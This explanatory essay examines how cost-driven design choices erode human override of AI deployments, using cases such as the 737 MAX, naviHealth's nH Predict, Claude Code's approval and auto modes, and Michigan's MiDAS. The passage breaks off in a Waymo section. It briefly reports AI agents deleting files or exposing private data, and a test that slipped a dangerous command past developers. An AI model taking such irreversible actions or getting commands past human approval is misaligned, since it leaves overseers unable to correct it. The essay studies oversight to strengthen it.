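# How design choices remove human override from AI deployments, and how deployers can keep it

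## What a working human override needs

An override is a human decision that stops, reverses or replaces what an AI system is doing or has decided. A radiologist who rewrites an AI-drafted scan report is overriding the system, as is a clinical director who takes the drafting tool out of service. Deployers, the organisations that use AI in their own work, usually say their people can do both, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers, the companies that build the systems, often supply an override button.

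A deployer can lose the ability to override an AI system without deciding to give it up. It might close the old manual process to save money, drop the reject button when merging two screens, or let the last people who knew the work retire. The rules still name someone who may intervene, but that person may no longer be able to. Much of the best evidence on how this happens predates current AI and comes from aircraft, industrial plants and public offices, so it applies only partly to today's systems.

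### Six conditions

To override an AI system, a person needs six things, which together make up an override path: a control that acts on the system, the authority to use it, readable information about what the system is doing, the skill to judge and do the work, enough time, and another way to get the work done.

This list draws on several overlapping accounts. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives four requirements from the aim of reducing risk. The overseer must have an action available that makes a real difference, know enough to choose it, be in a state to carry it out, and want to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) covers both whether the person is able to act (authority, skill, willingness) and whether the intervention is feasible at that moment, given its effort, cost and urgency. *Meaningful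 human control* (2021) separates authority from ability and counts tools and time as part of ability. For example, a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off the AI's recommendations has the authority but lacks the ability.

For an organisation, the most important requirement may be an alternative way of working, though none of these accounts gives it a separate heading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which is mostly about much larger disasters, argues that an organisation can keep legal authority and physical access and still find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

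Willingness is not among the six. When staff hold back because of targets or fear of blame, it seems fair to count that as lost authority, since permission means little if people are punished for using it. Sterz and colleagues are right that plain indifference also defeats oversight, but no override path can fix that.

### An insurer that cannot switch off

A hypothetical insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and employs 40 adjusters, who settle 25 each. It then introduces an AI system that reads, decides and pays claims. Over three years, the team shrinks to six people, who handle the odd cases the system refers to them. Under the procedure from the first year, the head of claims may still suspend the system at any time.

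One Monday she discovers that the system has been underpaying for water damage. The switch works, nobody disputes her authority, and the evidence is clear. But six adjusters settle 150 claims a day. If she suspends the system, the backlog will grow by 850 claims a day, and after ten working days 8,500 customers will be waiting. She leaves it running and asks the provider for a fix.

The insurer could have lost any of the other five conditions just as easily, with the same procedure in force throughout.

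| Condition | How the insurer could lose it |
|---|---|
| Control | A redesign moves the suspend function to an administrator account that only the provider can open |
| Authority | A director lets it be known that suspensions count against the department's targets |
| Readable information | A new version gives a sum for each claim and no grounds, so nobody can tell which sums are wrong |
| Skill | The remaining adjusters have not valued a flooded kitchen in three years |
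| Time | Payments leave the bank seconds after the decision |
| Another way to do the work | A team of forty has become a team of six |

### The argument, premise by premise

The general claim is that the override fails if any one condition is lost, even though the written procedure has not changed. This claim rests on three premises, some stronger than others.

An override fails if any one of the six conditions is missing. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a setting in which nobody takes account of what the overseer does. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, covers the opposite case, in which a working emergency button protects hardly anyone if the operator lacks information, training, physical access or time.

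Not every deployment needs every condition. A marketing team that can go without slogans for a week can switch off the AI tool that suggests them, so it needs no other way to do the work. How fully each condition must be met also varies, which is why Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. A factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions committee may need only the power to disregard a recommendation. Some hazards develop too fast for any human to respond, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves collisions and loss of balance to automatic protection. That may well be the safer design, but it replaces human override in those moments and shouldn't be counted as a form of it.

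A deployment can also lose one condition without the others, as the insurer's table suggests, but in practice they tend to be lost together. Sterz and colleagues point out that time pressure first damages the overseer's understanding of the situation. In extreme cases it also removes control, because the overseer has only a split second to overwrite an output. A deployer who gives up one condition may therefore lose a second.

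The weakest premise is that the procedure stays unchanged. It holds because deployers tend to write down who may intervene and how, but not the skill, time and spare capacity required, which depend on rotas, budgets and memories. Deployers could record these too. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the EU's data protection supervisor, includes a maximum workload per shift and an up-to-date record of the competences that each role needs. A deployer that adopts both will at least have a document that goes visibly out of date, though somebody still has to compare it with the staff who are actually there.

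Formal authority to override a system isn't enough when other conditions are missing, as a case from Poland shows. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) describes how the country's public employment service used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisors had formal authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. The way results were presented also made it hard to judge whether they fit the person. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The algorithm used data like age, education and work history and was far simpler than a current AI model, but the advisors' obstacles had little to do with how it reached its answers. This single case doesn't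 show how common the pattern is.

### Stopping, vetoing, correcting, rolling back, falling back

People use "override" for at least five different acts, and a deployer may be able to do only some of them.

Stopping the system prevents new decisions but does not undo those it has already made. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, because other copies may still be running and other people or programs may already have acted on its output.

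A veto is narrower because it blocks a decision without replacing it. If an adjuster blocks a payment before it goes out, the customer is left without a decision. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on autonomous diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes judging every deployment by a single question, whether a patient or clinician can stop an output from taking clinical effect without human review. The question is useful, but it mainly tests for a veto. A clinic could hold back a doubtful diagnosis yet have nobody who can make a better one.

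Correcting a decision means supplying a better answer, which takes more skill than vetoing it. An adjuster may sense that £900 is too little for a ruined floor without knowing what the floor is worth.

Rolling back means undoing what the system has already done, in this case by reopening the water damage claims from earlier months and paying the difference. Payment errors are fairly easy to correct. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) may also delete files without notice or make private data public. Nobody can make published data private again. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that effective oversight may be impossible where agents take consequential and irreversible actions. A human has to check those actions beforehand, because a later check cannot undo them.

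Falling back keeps the service running once the AI system is off. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the cyber security agencies of the United States (CISA), Australia (ASD's ACSC) and several allies tell operators of critical infrastructure to plan how they would bypass or replace an AI system, and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. A fallback may therefore be older rule-based software rather than people with paper forms, provided that whatever broke the AI system doesn't break the software too. The insurer's stop button is of little use because its fallback is six adjusters.

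### One case or the whole system

These acts happen at two levels. A case-level override replaces the system's output in one case, such as a claim or a diagnosis. A system-level override takes the whole system out of use, temporarily or permanently. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology examples, a radiologist changes one AI-generated report, while a clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. Some overrides fall between the two levels, as when a hospital committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients.

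An adjuster needs a file and perhaps half an hour to override one claim, but the insurer needs people or other software to handle 1,000 claims a day if it overrides the whole system. A long record of overrides on single claims is good evidence that the control works, that staff feel free to use it, and that some of them can still judge a claim, but it isn't evidence that the company could get through a week without the system.

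Reviewing individual cases cannot reveal every reason to override the whole system. Gaube and colleagues note that some problems, such as unequal treatment of different groups, require monitoring across many decisions. An underpayment of four per cent, for example, looks insignificant in a single file. Whoever can see the aggregate results therefore needs the authority to act on them. The EDPS checklist lists this "stop-the-line" authority separately from the power to override single decisions. Operators should be able to halt the entire system, without fear of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic fault.

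### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation itself weakens the skills people need to override it. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and, briefly, flight decks. The paper reports no experiment of its own and bases its argument on other people's studies.

When designers regard the human operator as unreliable, they automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

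Operators need practised skill to take over a process. Experienced operators can move it to a new level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas under inexperienced operators it swings back and forth around the target. This physical skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may now be a novice. Operators also need knowledge of the process. They build it by acting and seeing the results, for which classroom teaching is a poor substitute, and they recall it easily only if they use it often.

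A working override also requires the operator to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in a hurry has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

Operators take over when something is already wrong and conditions are unusual, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than normal. But automation has given them less practice, and their own clumsy corrections add to the work.

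People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Alarms can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

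Bainbridge concludes from this, in what she calls perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training humans. She also worries that the next generation of operators will not have learned the work by hand, as most people monitoring plants in 1983 had.

The points about knowledge, current awareness and checking a faster decision-maker plausibly apply to AI, and later authors have thought so. The point about manual skill mostly doesn't, at least in an insurance office. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed cases from three fields that depend on technology and found the ironies still present, although the machines had become faster and more reliable. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) holds that the original warnings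 apply to AI and that AI adds new ones, including that the system is hard to understand at all. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a change in the job itself, from supervising an automated process to evaluating finished work. That may well be harder than reading a gauge since, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, a long text or a piece of code often has no single correct answer to check it against. Their position paper describes the evidence that Bainbridge's irony holds for AI agents as still emerging. Direct measurements of skill loss among people who work with AI are separate evidence, and the case that the irony applies to current systems depends more on them than on the analogy with earlier automation.

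### Why the loss is quiet

An override disappears unnoticed when its loss is a side effect of choices made for cost, speed or simplicity, and when normal operation does not reveal the loss.

The choices often have sensible reasons. *Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges that oversight can add significant cost and undercut the main attraction of agents, that they work by themselves. The insurer saved thirty-four salaries, and each departure made sense in the year it happened. There was no proposal to abolish the head of claims' power to suspend the system, so staff had nothing to object to.

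A deployer seldom needs the override in normal operation, so its loss is easy to miss. The insurer's managers see claims settled per day and cost per claim, and both improve as the adjusters leave. Automation research has found a related effect. According to slides from the National Academies on a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li, people's awareness of what is happening falls as the degree of automation rises, even while the automation is working well. Bainbridge also described how automatic controllers can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend isn't visible until it is beyond control, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

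EDPS suggests that organisations track how often staff override the system, but this rate is ambiguous on its own. If it falls from five per cent to one, the system may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking its output. EDPS also recommends testing operators' decisions without the system from time to time, which helps distinguish between these explanations.

A deployer may remove an override openly, because human intervention was making results worse. Quiet losses are harder to count, since an organisation that has lost its override and never needed it has nothing to report. Baxter and colleagues relied on published and reported cases and said that they could not tell how widespread the problems were. The same limit applies here.

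## Override controls that are removed, narrowed or discouraged

Lost overrides are easiest to study in aviation, because accidents leave a long public record. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The system applied fixed rules to a sensor reading and used no AI, but the case shows in unusual detail how a manufacturer can narrow a human override without changing the emergency procedure.

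### The switches on the 737 MAX

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an airliner's tail, and its angle (the trim) helps raise or lower the nose. Pilots of a 737 can move it with an electric motor, using switches under their thumbs, or by hand with a large wheel between their seats. The flight control computers can also move it with the motor. Pilots can stop the motor with two cutout switches, also between the seats, if the stabilizer moves when it shouldn't.

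*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, the rule under which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, let the MAX fly again in late 2020, describes how the two switches changed. On earlier 737s, one switch ("auto") cut off the computers' trim commands and the other ("main") cut off the pilots' own, so a pilot could shut out the computers and keep trimming with the electric thumb switches. Boeing wired the MAX's switches in series, so that either one cuts off both. A MAX pilot who stops the automatic trim therefore also loses electric trim and has to turn the trim wheel by hand.

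The automatic system was MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Boeing added it so that the MAX would comply with regulations, which require that a pilot has to pull harder on the control column as the wing meets the air at a steeper angle. When a sensor reported a steep angle and the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. The original version could act on a single sensor. In both accidents, that sensor gave a false reading while its circuit still worked, so the computers accepted the reading as valid.

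Boeing narrowed a second override so that MCAS could work. On earlier 737s, a pilot can interrupt automatic nose-down trim by pulling the column back, as most people would do anyway if the nose dropped. The MAX has the same feature, but the computers disable it while MCAS is giving a command. The FAA explains that aircraft usually reach a steep angle because the pilot is pulling back, so a cutout triggered by pulling back would have stopped MCAS when it was supposed to act.

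That conflict also arises outside aircraft. If designers build a system to resist what a person is doing, the person can't stop it with the same action and needs a separate control. On the MAX, that control was the pair of cutout switches, which also disabled the electric trim. The thumb switches could counter a single MCAS command, but on the accident flights each use of them reset the system, which could then push the nose down again.

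### Would the old switches have helped?

The switches would have made no difference on the first flight, operated by Lion Air. Baker and Gates (2019) write in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (The Seattle Times) that the pilots apparently did not know MCAS existed and never reached the procedure that uses the switches.

Five months later, the Ethiopian Airlines pilots seem to have recognised the problem and cut power to the electric trim, as the checklist required. They then could not turn the trim wheel by hand. The FAA attributes the heavy forces to a stabilizer far out of position combined with excessive speed. The pilots appear to have switched the power back on, which also reactivated MCAS, and the aircraft dived.

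Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told Baker and Gates he had no doubt that the old switches would have saved the second aircraft. With those switches, Boeing could have told pilots after the first crash to turn off only the automatic trim, and they could have kept trimming with their thumb switches. KUOW's *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says* also reports that Boeing strongly disagreed, replying that the correct procedure had always been to use both switches, on the old model and the new, regardless of the wiring.

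Boeing's position has some support. A veteran 737 test pilot and a spokesman for a pilots' union both said they could think of no existing procedure that used only one switch. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and pilot, defended the simpler design, arguing that someone pulling on the column with 80 to 100 pounds of force is in no condition to troubleshoot. The old wiring would therefore have saved the aircraft only if someone had also written a new procedure for it, so Lemme is more certain than the evidence justifies.

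But Boeing's reply also explains how the option could disappear with so little notice. No procedure used it, so no procedure had to change when Boeing removed it. When the FAA listed the differences between the models for pilots, it recorded only new labels on the switch panel. A deployer that checks a redesign only against its written procedures would miss this kind of loss. To catch it, the deployer would have to ask what staff can do with the present controls, including things nobody has told them to do.

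### What regulators required

Before the MAX could carry passengers again, the FAA required new flight control software. MCAS now needs readings from both sensors, and if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers disable it for the rest of the flight. It can act only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle, and it can't move the stabilizer too far for the pilot to hold the nose with the column alone. The computers also monitor each other for faulty trim commands. The FAA revised the emergency checklists, and it and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe concluded that airline pilots needed special training, including time in a full simulator.

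It also required a working alert for disagreement between the sensors. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but a mistake in the display software made it work only on aircraft with an optional gauge. Boeing found the error after the MAX had entered service.

Many commenters on the draft rule wanted the old switches back, and some wanted a dedicated switch for MCAS. The FAA declined both requests. It reasoned that if the computers detect a fault and disable MCAS, the pilots don't need the cutout switches and can still use their thumb switches. If they do use the cutout switches, they can turn the trim wheel by hand, which the FAA had found to require an acceptable amount of force when it measured it. Pulling back on the column still doesn't interrupt MCAS.

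| What the pilot does | Earlier 737 | MAX at the time of the accidents | MAX after the 2020 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips one cutout switch | Stops either the computers' electric trim or the pilot's | Stops both | Stops both |
| Pulls the column back | Interrupts automatic nose-down trim | Does not interrupt MCAS | Does not interrupt MCAS, but is enough to control the nose |
| Trims by thumb | Moves the stabilizer | Moves the stabilizer and resets MCAS, which can act again | Moves the stabilizer without resetting MCAS |

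So the FAA reduced the need for the override without changing its design. That's defensible when engineers can list the ways a system fails and test them, as the FAA did with analysis, simulators and flight tests. Deployers of AI models rarely have such a list, so they have more reason to keep a control that stops only the automation.

Designers can easily, and accidentally, build a control that stops the AI but also prevents people from doing its work. For example, the hypothetical insurer's software might have one button that suspends the AI system and also closes the screen on which adjusters edit claims. If the head of claims presses it to stop wrong payments, her staff can't make the right ones until somebody turns the AI back on.

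### Targets that make an override costly

People who are entitled to use an override may also have reasons not to, even when it works. The best-documented case is naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. It manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide public health benefits to older and disabled people. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in its database and predicts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

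Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the medical news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for case managers. In 2022 they were to keep stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had projected, and in 2023 within less than 1%. The tightening may be a little smaller than it looks, because the 2023 document counted patients who left early and the 2022 document did not mention them.

The company calculated the variance across all of a case manager's patients together, so each override left less room for the next, even when both were right. If the software projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101. If one of them needed five more days of intravenous antibiotics, the case manager could support the extension, but the other nine would then have to leave a total of four days early for her to meet the target.

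Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target exposed them to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals that included length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she attributed to her caseload, so her dismissal can't be clearly attributed to overriding the software. Several former employees thought the software was useful but objected that managers had started treating its forecasts as deadlines after UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020.

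UnitedHealth denies this. It told STAT that the 1% figure was one of several measures, that supervisors did not judge anyone by it alone or apply it to individual patients, and that medical directors decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it, and any case that might end in a denial goes to one of about 122 physicians.

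A length-of-stay target discourages the coordinator from approving care, even though approval is her only power and the arrangement is therefore generous on paper. Approving more days than the software projected raises her variance, while referring the case for denial doesn't. The former case managers also described their position as weaker than the company's account suggests. They said they had to ask for extensions and that most of their requests failed.

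### What the courts have established so far

Patients' families sued in November 2023, and the case is still far from a verdict. ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023) shows that the plaintiffs took the 1% target from STAT, so the complaint doesn't independently confirm it. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the widely repeated "90% error rate" to the share of appealed denials that were overturned. That share doesn't measure how often the software was wrong, because only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint, and they probably had stronger cases than the rest.

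A judge has dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of good faith to proceed. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. Those records could show whether staff were penalized for departing from the prediction. The order does not settle whether naviHealth used the software to decide coverage at all.

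The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth brought in a new manager and new software at the same time, so it is unclear from the increase alone how much of it was due to staff deferring to the software.

In May, the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may be pushed back. On 1 September, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), a magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer, gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines.

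According to press reports, the American property company Zillow also limited how far its staff could change prices set by an algorithm. Zillow used the algorithm to price the houses it bought and resold, until it closed that business. A predicted stay that is too short mostly harms the patient, whereas Zillow itself stood to lose money when it overpaid for a house. If the reports are right, a company may restrict its staff's corrections even when its own money is at risk.

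### Approval steps in AI agents

People who hold the override on an AI agent often weaken it themselves. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could let it proceed without asking, and many did.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users turned on full automatic approval more often as they gained experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to above 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted the agent more often, so the rise in automatic approval may not mean they were giving up supervision. Users with around ten sessions interrupted on 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), and more experienced users on about 9%.

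Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Users who approve every step can object at that point and seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to interrupt to object. If experienced users had simply stopped watching, automatic approval would have risen but interruptions would not.

This reading is reasonable, but the data only partly support it. The two rates describe experienced users as a group, so some may approve everything without looking while others do most of the interrupting. People who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who give up after ten. And interruptions are often not corrections. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, about a third supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17% came when the agent was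 slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had enough help to carry on alone.

In Anthropic's figures for its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A falling override rate can mean that the agent has improved or that staff are paying less attention, but the rising success rate makes it less likely that inattention explains the whole drop.

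An interruption also comes too late for an action that nobody can undo, such as an email to a customer, but an approval step can still prevent it. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. A deployer could require approval for only those actions and let the rest run, so that staff would get far fewer requests and might read each one.

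Supervising every step also gets harder as the work gets longer. In the same sample, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Part of the gap may arise because experienced users, who allow more freedom anyway, bring harder tasks. Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops are useful, but they aren't a human override because they depend on the agent noticing that something is unclear.

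### How good was the veto?

The case for keeping the approval step depends on whether people use it to refuse requests. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

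Anthropic published a better measure in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default on most Claude Code plans. In this mode, software decides whether each action may go ahead. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes Anthropic's test, which involved 1,053 paid developers who did not know what the study was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same actions.

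The company selling the product commissioned that comparison, and the paid participants may have had less to lose than developers working on their own systems. Even so, the gap is so large that a more realistic setting would have to change the result a great deal to make human approval look like a serious safeguard. Willison, an independent developer who often writes about the security of these tools, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He still wants more independent confirmation, particularly on attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, and points out that 11% of the dangerous actions would have got through.

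Under the new default, users no longer have a veto over each action unless they ask for it, and mainly keep the power to interrupt. But most users were getting little from the veto, so they have lost much less in practice than on paper. The reverse happened with the 737 MAX, where the pilots' options shrank while the written procedure stayed the same.

### Reviewers without time to refuse

Many people who review AI decisions work all day against a quota. Rejecting a decision takes longer than accepting it, because the reviewer has to write down reasons and often redo the work. The quota therefore limits how many decisions a reviewer can reject, however many are wrong.

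At the hypothetical insurer, an adjuster who settles 25 claims by hand in an eight-hour day spends about 19 minutes on each. If the company now asks her to review 100 of the AI system's decisions a day, and each check takes three minutes, the checks fill five hours. She can redo nine claims in the remaining three. If she finds fifteen wrong decisions, she must either let six of them through or miss her quota. If she lets them through, her manager will see a refusal rate of 9% and may well conclude that the system is right 91% of the time.

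One naviHealth case manager told Ross and Herman that her list of 27 patients had grown to 40 in a recent week. If she had divided an eight-hour day equally among them, each patient would have had about 18 minutes when there were 27 and 12 minutes when there were 40, for gathering records, holding meetings and speaking to the family. She said doing all of it properly was "impossible". The physicians above the case managers may have been short of time too. When staff complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor answered that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and trains its physicians to read every document.

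According to Potter, a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, a doctor took part in every decision but could not have read any of the files.

Giving reviewers more time wouldn't solve all of this, because people also tend to accept automated outputs even when available evidence contradicts them, which researchers call automation bias. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion article, cites older flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots sometimes failed to act on a problem because the automation had not flagged it, and sometimes followed a faulty prompt without checking it against their other instruments. Error rates were around 55% in scenarios where the information needed to catch the problem was available.

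Those pilots were trained professionals, so inexperience doesn't obviously explain the result. How far the number applies to people who review claims or scans is less certain. The article suggests that after the hundredth scan a radiologist will drift from reading the image to confirming the machine's answer, but this is an illustration, not a measurement. Anthropic's test is closer to current AI, and its result is worse than the pilots'. However, the test doesn't show why the developers approved the command. Some may have read it and trusted the agent, and others may not have read it.

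Too little time, fear of missing a target and automation bias all produce the same record, a long run of acceptances, but each needs a different remedy. The timing of refusals can help a deployer tell them apart. If refusals become rarer when the queue is long, the reviewers probably need fewer cases. If refusals become rarer near the end of a target period, the target is the more likely cause. If reviewers with light workloads and nothing to fear still accept answers that the case file contradicts, the deployer will probably have to change the order of the work, for instance by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's.

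## Manual workflows that are shut down

A reviewer who rejects an AI decision still has to complete the case another way, usually through the manual workflow, meaning the staff, forms, tools and procedures for doing the task without the AI system. Deployers tend to shut down this workflow step by step, and each step saves money or removes a nuisance.

### How a manual workflow closes

At first, staff and the AI system often work through the same cases while managers compare the results. This is expensive, and after six months of close agreement managers learn very little from another month of comparison, so they stop. But they have tested the system only on the cases that came up in those six months.

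The staff now have no cases to work on, and moving them to other jobs is better for the budget and probably for them. Their old software still costs licence fees and is a security risk if nobody maintains it, so the IT department is right to retire it. Keeping records in two formats can cause discrepancies, so the deployer keeps only the new one. After that, the old software couldn't open current cases even if the deployer renewed the licence. Finally, managers cut the team to the number needed for exceptions, the cases that the AI system refers to people, because no other work is left.

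The order varies, but the early steps are much easier to reverse. A manager can restart parallel running within days while the staff are still employed, but once they have left, she has to hire new people and rebuild their tools. Each step also strengthens the case for the next, since organizations rarely want to pay for software that has no users.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) calls the underlying error capability masking. The AI's output looks so much like the staff's that managers conclude they no longer need the staff's skills. A firm can then keep up its output while losing its ability to recover from a failure, even if no one acts in bad faith. The paper explains how this could happen, drawing mainly on software development, but it has no new data and doesn't measure how often it happens.

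### The arithmetic of a five-day suspension

A hypothetical service receives 4,000 cases a day. Its AI system closes 3,800 and refers the other 200 to a team of 20 people, who handle 10 each. An auditor then finds signs of a fault, and the managers consider suspending the system for a five-day investigation. In that time 20,000 cases would arrive, the team would close 1,000, and 19,000 would remain open. The service would need 400 people to handle every case by hand.

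That figure may be too high, because exceptions are usually harder than ordinary cases. If one person can close 20 ordinary cases a day, the service needs 190 people for those and 20 for the exceptions. The total of 210 is still more than ten times the size of its current team.

The backlog is limited to five days' worth of cases if the investigation clears the system, which can then probably work through the 19,000 cases quickly. If the investigation confirms a serious fault, the backlog keeps growing by 3,800 cases a day while the managers recruit. If they need three months, or about 60 working days, to hire and train 380 people, 247,000 cases will be waiting by then, including the 19,000 from the investigation. The enlarged team will only be able to keep pace with new cases.

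The off switch works, but the managers can hardly use it. It would not make sense to keep 380 spare people on the payroll in case they are needed for a week. A cheaper option is to suspend the system for part of the work. If the fault affects only one kind of case, and that kind is a tenth of the cases the system closes, a partial suspension leaves 1,900 cases over five days. At 20 a day, that is just under five days' extra work for each member of the team. But the managers first have to know that the fault is confined to those cases, and they may need the investigation to find that out.

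### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) decide whether people had committed benefit fraud, without staff confirming the finding. MiDAS was rule-based software, not AI in the current sense. It had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan had the highest fraud penalties in the country. Government Technology reports that the state charged many of the accused tens of thousands of dollars and collected the money from their wages and tax refunds.

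The error rate depends on which cases one counts. A state review made public in December 2016 found that 93% of the findings it examined were wrong, a figure that covers cases decided by the computer, according to Associated Press (2017). The state auditor had earlier found that only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). As with the UnitedHealth denials, that figure covers only people who appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a lower rate. The agency was working through about 28,000 cases from the period and had reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed that year.

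None of these rates covers all 53,633 flags, but Government Technology puts the number of people falsely accused at 20,000 or more. If each of them was flagged once, at least 37% of the flags were wrong.

The workflow no longer had an adjudicator to read a flagged claim and decide on it before the state imposed a penalty. People could still appeal to a judge, but this check came late and the judges were overloaded. FOX 17 (2016), drawing on the auditor's work, reported that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, apparently including cases that did not involve fraud. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency did not give people proper notice of the accusations, so some missed the deadline to appeal.

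The agency could have paused fraud penalties and the state would have collected some money later, so a shortage of staff doesn't explain why this went on for 22 months. In August 2015 the agency kept MiDAS but began requiring a person to verify each fraud finding. Government Technology cites records indicating that officials should have known more than a year earlier about a problem with the data. The agency would not confirm or deny that something had gone wrong when it moved records from its 30-year-old mainframe. Adjudicators reading the files might well have noticed the problem, so the agency probably lost a source of warnings as well as a check on fraud findings.

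### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo both provides and deploys the AI system in its driverless taxis. When the driving software can't resolve a situation, it asks a remote assistant for advice, which it may accept or reject. The assistants do not steer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

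On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that the car may proceed. The company added these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). This time, requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

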